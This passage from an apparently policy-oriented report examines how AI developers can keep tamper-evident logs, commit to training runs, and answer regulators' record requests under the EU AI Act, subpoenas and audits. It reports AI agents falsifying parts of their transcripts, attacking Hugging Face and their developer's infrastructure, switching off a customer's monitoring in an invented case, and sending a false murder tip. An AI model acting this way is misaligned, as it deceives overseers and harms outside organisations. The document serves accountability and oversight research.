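- The published hash can't bring back a lost record.
- The recorder doesn't capture what happens inside the model or messages sent through other channels.
- If the blockchain is unavailable, actions continue without a published hash.
- An operator can delay publishing unless somebody is watching for gaps.

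The prototype also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because of privacy and intellectual property concerns. An AI developer would have to add the reasoning.

### Linking a log to its result

A company may have a perfectly preserved log and not know which of its products the log concerns. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed statement that links the log to the product. They work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing code. When agents finish a piece of work, such as a change to a program, the software lists in the statement the hash of every session that contributed to it. The statement also names the models and the accountable person, and can include the tools and any human reviewers.

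Before the company uses the new code, a separate system checks the signature and compares the hashes with the stored logs. If the statement is missing or a log doesn't match, the system blocks the change. At a frontier developer, this could link an altered reward function to the agent session that wrote it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the same idea to finished models, using signed statements that tie the data, code and settings to the exact model file. An auditor could use such a statement to check that customers received the version that staff had tested.

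Kainan and Hershman describe a design but don't report any results from using it. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that a statement is true or complete, and that signing a log doesn't prevent anyone from deleting it.

### Commitments to a training run

A hash can show that a checkpoint has not been replaced since the hash was recorded, but not how the developer produced the checkpoint. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check this. At random times, AI chips would save a hash of the model parameters held in their memory. The developer would keep the data, settings and checkpoints from the training run and give inspectors hashes of them. It could also commit to the data and settings before training began. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the training, on computers that both sides trusted, to check whether the declared data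 produced the hashed parameters.

The chips' own hashes are meant to expose runs that a developer never declared. Assuming 10 million advanced chips, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could sample enough of them to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. He left open how to detect a cleverly faked training history. He also suggested that companies start by voluntarily publishing hashes of their training records.

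Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made it harder to invent such a history afterwards. The developer hashes every item of training data, and then calculates

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r),

where d₁ to dₙ are the items and r is a number the developer chooses. The result, s, determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one letter of one document, the order comes out completely different and no longer fits the checkpoints. Inspectors can test the fit because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on.

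In experiments, mainly on a model with 124 million parameters, these tests needed about 1.3% of the computing power used for training, plus whatever inspectors used to rerun suspicious segments. The method can miss small additions of data, and it requires inspectors to see the developer's confidential data. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data as it goes. The invented reward change on day 41 happened during reinforcement learning.

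Researchers have since built faster and more thorough systems, but have tested them only on small models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that adds a signed entry to a chain at every training step and replays about 1% of steps. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and parameters. If a developer used undeclared data in 300 steps, the replays would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For ten steps, the chance would be about 10%.

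The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters. With training spread over two chips, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. An 80-day run could therefore take 15 days longer, which a frontier developer would resist. The fast version also relies on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the developer's own machines. It assumes that the developer can't forge or alter what the program does, which is a strong assumption about a company with hundreds of skilled engineers.

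*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) puts each round's checkpoints into a hash tree and draws the segments to rerun only after the trainer has committed to the tree's root. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because the checker trains a second model for comparison. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be at least two million times larger.

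Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every training step, and others that show only that a finished checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. Liu and Sharma cite one system of the first kind that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day.

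For now, a regulator could reasonably ask developers to make cryptographic commitments to their checkpoints, code and data lists, which costs almost nothing. Requiring proof of the whole training run would be premature.

### False and missing entries

If someone writes a false entry, the hash chain preserves it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to an agent's scaffold and then made the scaffold falsify its own log. In 14 runs the scaffold left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Any chain that began after OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts could also have passed verification.

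Logs can also be wrong without any dishonesty. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, rejected some of the model's replies and saved no trace of them. Reading logs carefully is an unreliable way to detect changes. One AI model detected 49% of the changes that researchers made to logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the intact logs. Another detected 85% of the changes but wrongly flagged 42% of the intact logs.

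A second log worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept this log where the scaffold couldn't reach it, and used it to record everything that passed between the scaffold and the model, the programs run and the files changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsifications. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 intact logs. The company that supplied the model had its own copies of all 708 exchanges in that test, and they matched the second log exactly.

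A frontier developer supplies its own model, so its copy of the log would not be independent. The second log would have to come from someone else, such as a cloud company, an outside evaluator or an organisation that the agent contacted. Hugging Face's records served as the second log in the July attack.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a company's own signed and chained entries can never establish that its log is complete. Suppose an agent's log lists three emails and passes every check. The log would look the same if the agent had sent a fourth email and not recorded it. Only an independent record, such as the mail server's, could show whether there was a fourth email. Similarly, an auditor who finds one unlogged safety test has disproved a developer's claim to have logged them all. To support the claim, the auditor would need something like a cloud company's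 record of all the computing power the developer used.

Developers can also make some omissions harder. *No Decision Without a Record* describes a system that blocks an agent's action until the record of that action is safely stored. A developer could apply the same rule to releases, so that nobody could publish a model until the reason for releasing it was on file. The reason might still be untrue, and staff might find a way around the system.

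### Deleting personal data from a chain

Privacy law may require a developer to erase a conversation whose record sits in the middle of a chain. If the chain contains the conversation itself, erasing it leaves a gap that looks like tampering. Developers can avoid this by storing the encrypted conversation separately and putting only its hash in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, erases the encrypted contents once the retention period ends, but keeps the entry and its hash and adds a new entry to record the erasure. Anyone can still verify the chain and see that the developer erased something, but they can't read the erased contents.

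A developer can also destroy the encryption key, which makes every copy of the record unreadable, including forgotten backups. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software derives each action's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting only that action's key isn't enough. The developer must also destroy or replace the batch key and protect the remaining actions with a new one.

The hash left behind can still reveal information about the erased entry. If the entry was only a phone number, a computer could hash every possible number in minutes and find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a random number to the entry before hashing it, then destroying that number when it erases the entry. Whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details still identify a person, so Bindschaedler and colleagues don't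 claim that it does.

A developer could use privacy as a pretext to erase awkward evidence. The entry that records an erasure should state the legal ground and name who approved it, and the software should block the erasure of anything under a legal hold. If the developer also keeps signed statements like those Kainan and Hershman propose, investigators can see which model did the work and who was accountable for it after the log is gone.

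## Handing over records on request

A tamper-evident log helps officials only if they ask for it. Lawmakers like on-request duties because they create little extra work for developers until someone has a reason to look. But the person asking usually knows far less about the files than the company does. The European Union has had the power to demand frontier developers' records since August 2026, and OpenAI voluntarily let outside investigators see some of its records that summer.

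### An EU request from start to finish

Suppose the customer in the invented case, whose monitoring the model switched off, is a European company. It can complain to the AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, or the Commission can send a formal request immediately.

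*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The additional information could include test transcripts, emails and the manager's reason for the release, if anyone wrote it down. The Commission doesn't need evidence of a breach to make a request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

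The Act sets no standard deadline. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. A file that the European Commission can't use counts as never received. A similar rule would have helped the news publishers who accuse OpenAI of compressing its chat logs into an unsearchable form.

Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's other rules for general-purpose models, which is 3% of turnover for a large company. *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1%, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Negligence is enough for a fine, whereas the American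 obstruction statute passed after Enron requires intent. Under both laws, officials first have to discover that something is missing.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate systemic risks and lets the Commission appoint outside experts. Under the implementing regulation, access may extend to everything the developer's employees can reach, including the model's parameters. In the invented case, the Office could rerun the first version of the test, provided the developer had kept the original instructions.

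The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show how officials are testing the model. This stops the developer from learning the test, but the Commission should then keep its own log, because a developer that disputes the result will want to see one.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. Signatories of the EU Code have to keep incident documentation for only five years, so a developer might delete it while a fine was still possible.

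A panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request. At least a third of the members, or 20 people, must authorise it. According to Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), they must also show that they can't do their task without the information and that they are asking for no more than they need. A "qualified alert" about a dangerous model requires a simple majority, or at least 31 members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The lower threshold for requests makes sense, because the experts may need the information to decide whether an alert is justified. The Commission can decline to act on either a request or an alert.

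### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine for ignoring that too.

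A second set of requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies volunteered and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October, 90 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Article 91 doesn't expressly require a company to stop deleting records when it receives a request, so the Commission should include that instruction in every request.

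*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. By early December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

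Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing models at the time. The Commission can request only what it needs to assess compliance with the Act, so if the exemption applies, a developer could argue that it need not hand over records of its most dangerous tests. The dispute shows that an on-request duty can be no broader than the law it helps to enforce, though it is too early to judge the EU's powers by their results.

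### How subpoenas differ

American officials usually demand records by subpoena, as California and Alabama did with OpenAI. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may demand records if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. State courts apply broadly similar tests. A company that objects can ask a judge to narrow the subpoena. If it loses and still refuses to comply, the judge can hold it in contempt.

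The two sides' lawyers often negotiate which files to search and which search terms to use. This protects companies from overly broad demands, but it can take months, and the company knows much better than the official which terms would find nothing.

### Three visits to OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so no subpoena was needed, but OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, but not the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. This gave them little opportunity to ask why on-call staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

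OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators' first report raised questions about how the company had put the datasets together, so they returned on 5 and 6 August to clarify this and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. They came back on 15 and 16 August, when OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts, 17 days after the first visit began.

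OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice. A less willing company could have stopped after the first visit, and the investigators would have had no right to another.

The terms also let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed at most thirty in the public one, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its emphasis and tone in places. The main safeguard was a front-page statement in which the investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report didn't acknowledge, and they said it hadn't.

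METR took no payment, but it accepted free computing credits for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and they write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on a company's invitation will feel the same pressure, which is a good reason to give somebody a legal right of access.

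### What auditors would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling the terms of access before anything goes wrong. Auditors would examine a developer's safety claims using non-public information, which could include the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates computing power, records of its decisions, and interviews with staff. How much they saw would depend on which of four "AI Assurance Levels" the audit aimed for.

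At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess particular systems. The proposal recommends this level as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At the second level, auditors see more internal information, trust the company's statements less and examine the whole organisation. The proposal recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

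METR's visit was probably closer to the first level than the second. The investigators saw unredacted transcripts, but they studied one incident using data that OpenAI had assembled. The levels would help readers interpret a report like this, because an auditor's finding of no other incidents is weak evidence if the auditor saw only what the company chose to provide.

The proposal would also make auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before people moved between auditors and developers. Audit conclusions would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI companies and could gain business from the proposal. The proposal draws on experience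 in other industries, and nobody has yet tested its two higher levels on a frontier developer.

The four arrangements give the company very different amounts of control.

| | EU request | American subpoena | Illinois audit | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The Commission wants to assess compliance | An authority investigates | The law, every year from 2028 | OpenAI's invitation |
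| Who sets the scope | The Commission | The authority, subject to a judge | The statute | OpenAI |
| What can happen if the company holds something back | A fine | A court order, then contempt | The auditor reports it | The investigators say so publicly |
| Who controls what the public sees | The Commission, within secrecy rules | The authority and the courts | The developer, which can redact the report | OpenAI, except for the terms and the redaction statement |

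### Knowing what to ask for

Even an official with every legal power has to describe the records they want. The table shows how an honest but unhelpful company could answer three requests in the invented case.

| The official asks for | The company provides |
|---|---|
| The evaluation results that supported the release | 0 failures in 200 runs |
| All results of the final monitoring test | 0 failures in 200 runs, because the first wording wasn't final |
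| Every run in the month before release in which the model could reach its monitoring software, including runs that staff set aside | All 400 runs, with the 4 failures |

Only someone who already suspected that a test had been discarded would think to write the third request. Threatening fines for incomplete answers doesn't solve this, because the first two answers are arguably complete.

Open questions help somewhat. When the Commission asks how many incidents there were, a company has to give a figure, but the figure depends on what the company counts as an incident. OpenAI could count only the attack on Hugging Face, or also count the agents' unauthorised internet access in May.

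A company may also discover that an answer was wrong after sending it. If an official had asked Anthropic in mid-September for all cases of its models contacting outsiders, an honest reply would have left out the false murder tip because the company had not yet detected it. Article 91 doesn't expressly require a company to correct an answer that it believed when it gave it. Legislators should add that requirement.

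### A list of what exists

The most useful remedy would be a compulsory index that lists a developer's records without revealing their contents. For the hypothetical case, the index would need only two lines.

| Test | Model version | Runs | Runs flagged | Used in release decision | Keep until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring, wording A | Checkpoint 88 | 200 | 4 | No | 2036 |
| Network monitoring, wording B | Checkpoint 88 | 200 | 0 | Yes | 2036 |

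An official who saw this would immediately ask about the first line. They wouldn't need to know anything about the company beforehand.

Other laws already require similar lists. Article 30 of the GDPR makes many organisations keep a register of how they use personal data, with planned deletion dates where possible, and show it to the regulator on request. The US Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to publish an index of their major information systems. In American lawsuits, a party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to challenge the claim.

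The software that launches a test could write the index entry, so keeping the index would take little work. At 500 bytes each, entries for 100,000 tests a year would take up 50 megabytes. The Commission could probably ask for an index under Article 91 now, but a developer that hadn't kept one would have to compile it from whatever records it still had.

Staff could give a test with embarrassing results a dull name in the index, so the software should fill in the number of runs and failures automatically. They could also run a test outside the system, though records of computing use might reveal it. The index would also be useful to a thief, so the developer should keep it confidential and show it only to people entitled to request records.

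Periodic summaries can serve a similar purpose with less detail. If a developer reported every quarter that it had run 400 safety tests and used 310 in its risk assessments, an official could ask about the other 90. But the summary would have to count the discarded tests, and companies won't volunteer that figure.

Standing access would let officials inspect records without sending a request each time. The implementing regulation already lets the Commission set the method and duration of real-time data sharing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts' input on "embedded evaluations" for a workshop. Someone who works with the records every week would be more likely to notice a discarded test. But standing access is expensive, and evaluators who spend months inside a company may start to share its assumptions. It seems justified only for the few developers with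 the most capable models.

Relying on whistleblowers takes officials less work. In the invented case, an engineer who attended the meeting could tell the AI Office exactly which test to ask for. But officials can't count on this, because it depends on someone being willing to risk their career.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers reasonably worry that a request will expose valuable methods. In the EU, the Commission sees everything it requests, but the rules restrict who else can see it. Once formal proceedings begin, the Commission can require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document or part of one, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each piece of information it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Requiring this detail is much better than letting a company label a whole folder a trade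 secret.

To guard against theft, officials can inspect the most dangerous material, such as a model's parameters or the details of an unfixed flaw, on the developer's premises. Illinois lets developers require the same of auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only a few members of the audit team, under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but this is riskier. Wijk and colleagues found that their own AI analysts were often unreliable, and a reader who can't see the original can't catch the mistakes.

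Officials should let a company refuse to send model parameters or a working cyberattack off-site, but only if it lets them inspect the material on its premises.

### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a client consult a lawyer without having to reveal the conversation. In *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, Madden advises companies on where privilege may exempt communications from the AI Office's requests. The limits of privilege against these requests are untested. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers aren't privileged in EU competition cases, and the Commission would probably argue for the same rule under the AI Act.

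In American law, attorney-client privilege covers in-house lawyers' advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that it protects communications and not the underlying facts. An engineer can't be made to reveal what they told the company's lawyer, but can be asked what the model did. Sending an existing log to a lawyer doesn't make the log privileged.

Companies can still try to use privilege to hide an investigation by having their lawyers commission it. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report on the breach. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have needed something similar for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

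Courts don't always decide this way, so a developer could reasonably hope to keep such a report secret. The law can reduce the damage by requiring engineers to write an incident record as part of their ordinary work, before and apart from any legal advice. The developer could then withhold its lawyers' opinion of the incident without withholding the facts.

### Too few people to read the answers

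A regulator can quickly request more records than it could read in a year. Christoph described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cited a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside help is also scarce. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the most experienced evaluators are likely to have had some.

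METR's investigation of one incident took three experts six days at OpenAI, even with a cooperative company and a large budget for AI analysis. An office that received similar material from several developers at once could easily end up like the FDA, sending letters and rarely following up on them.

This is a strong objection to requesting every record, but it is weaker against having the power to request them. With an index, officials could pick 20 transcripts at random instead of requesting 20,000. They would still need enough skilled staff to assess what they receive. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves.

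A developer is justified in withholding its lawyers' advice, and any customer data that is personal and irrelevant to the official's question. The risk of embarrassment or a lawsuit is not a good enough reason to withhold a record. Whenever a developer withholds a record, it should tell the official that the record exists, give the record's date and the reason for withholding it, and keep the record until someone independent has ruled on whether withholding it is justified.
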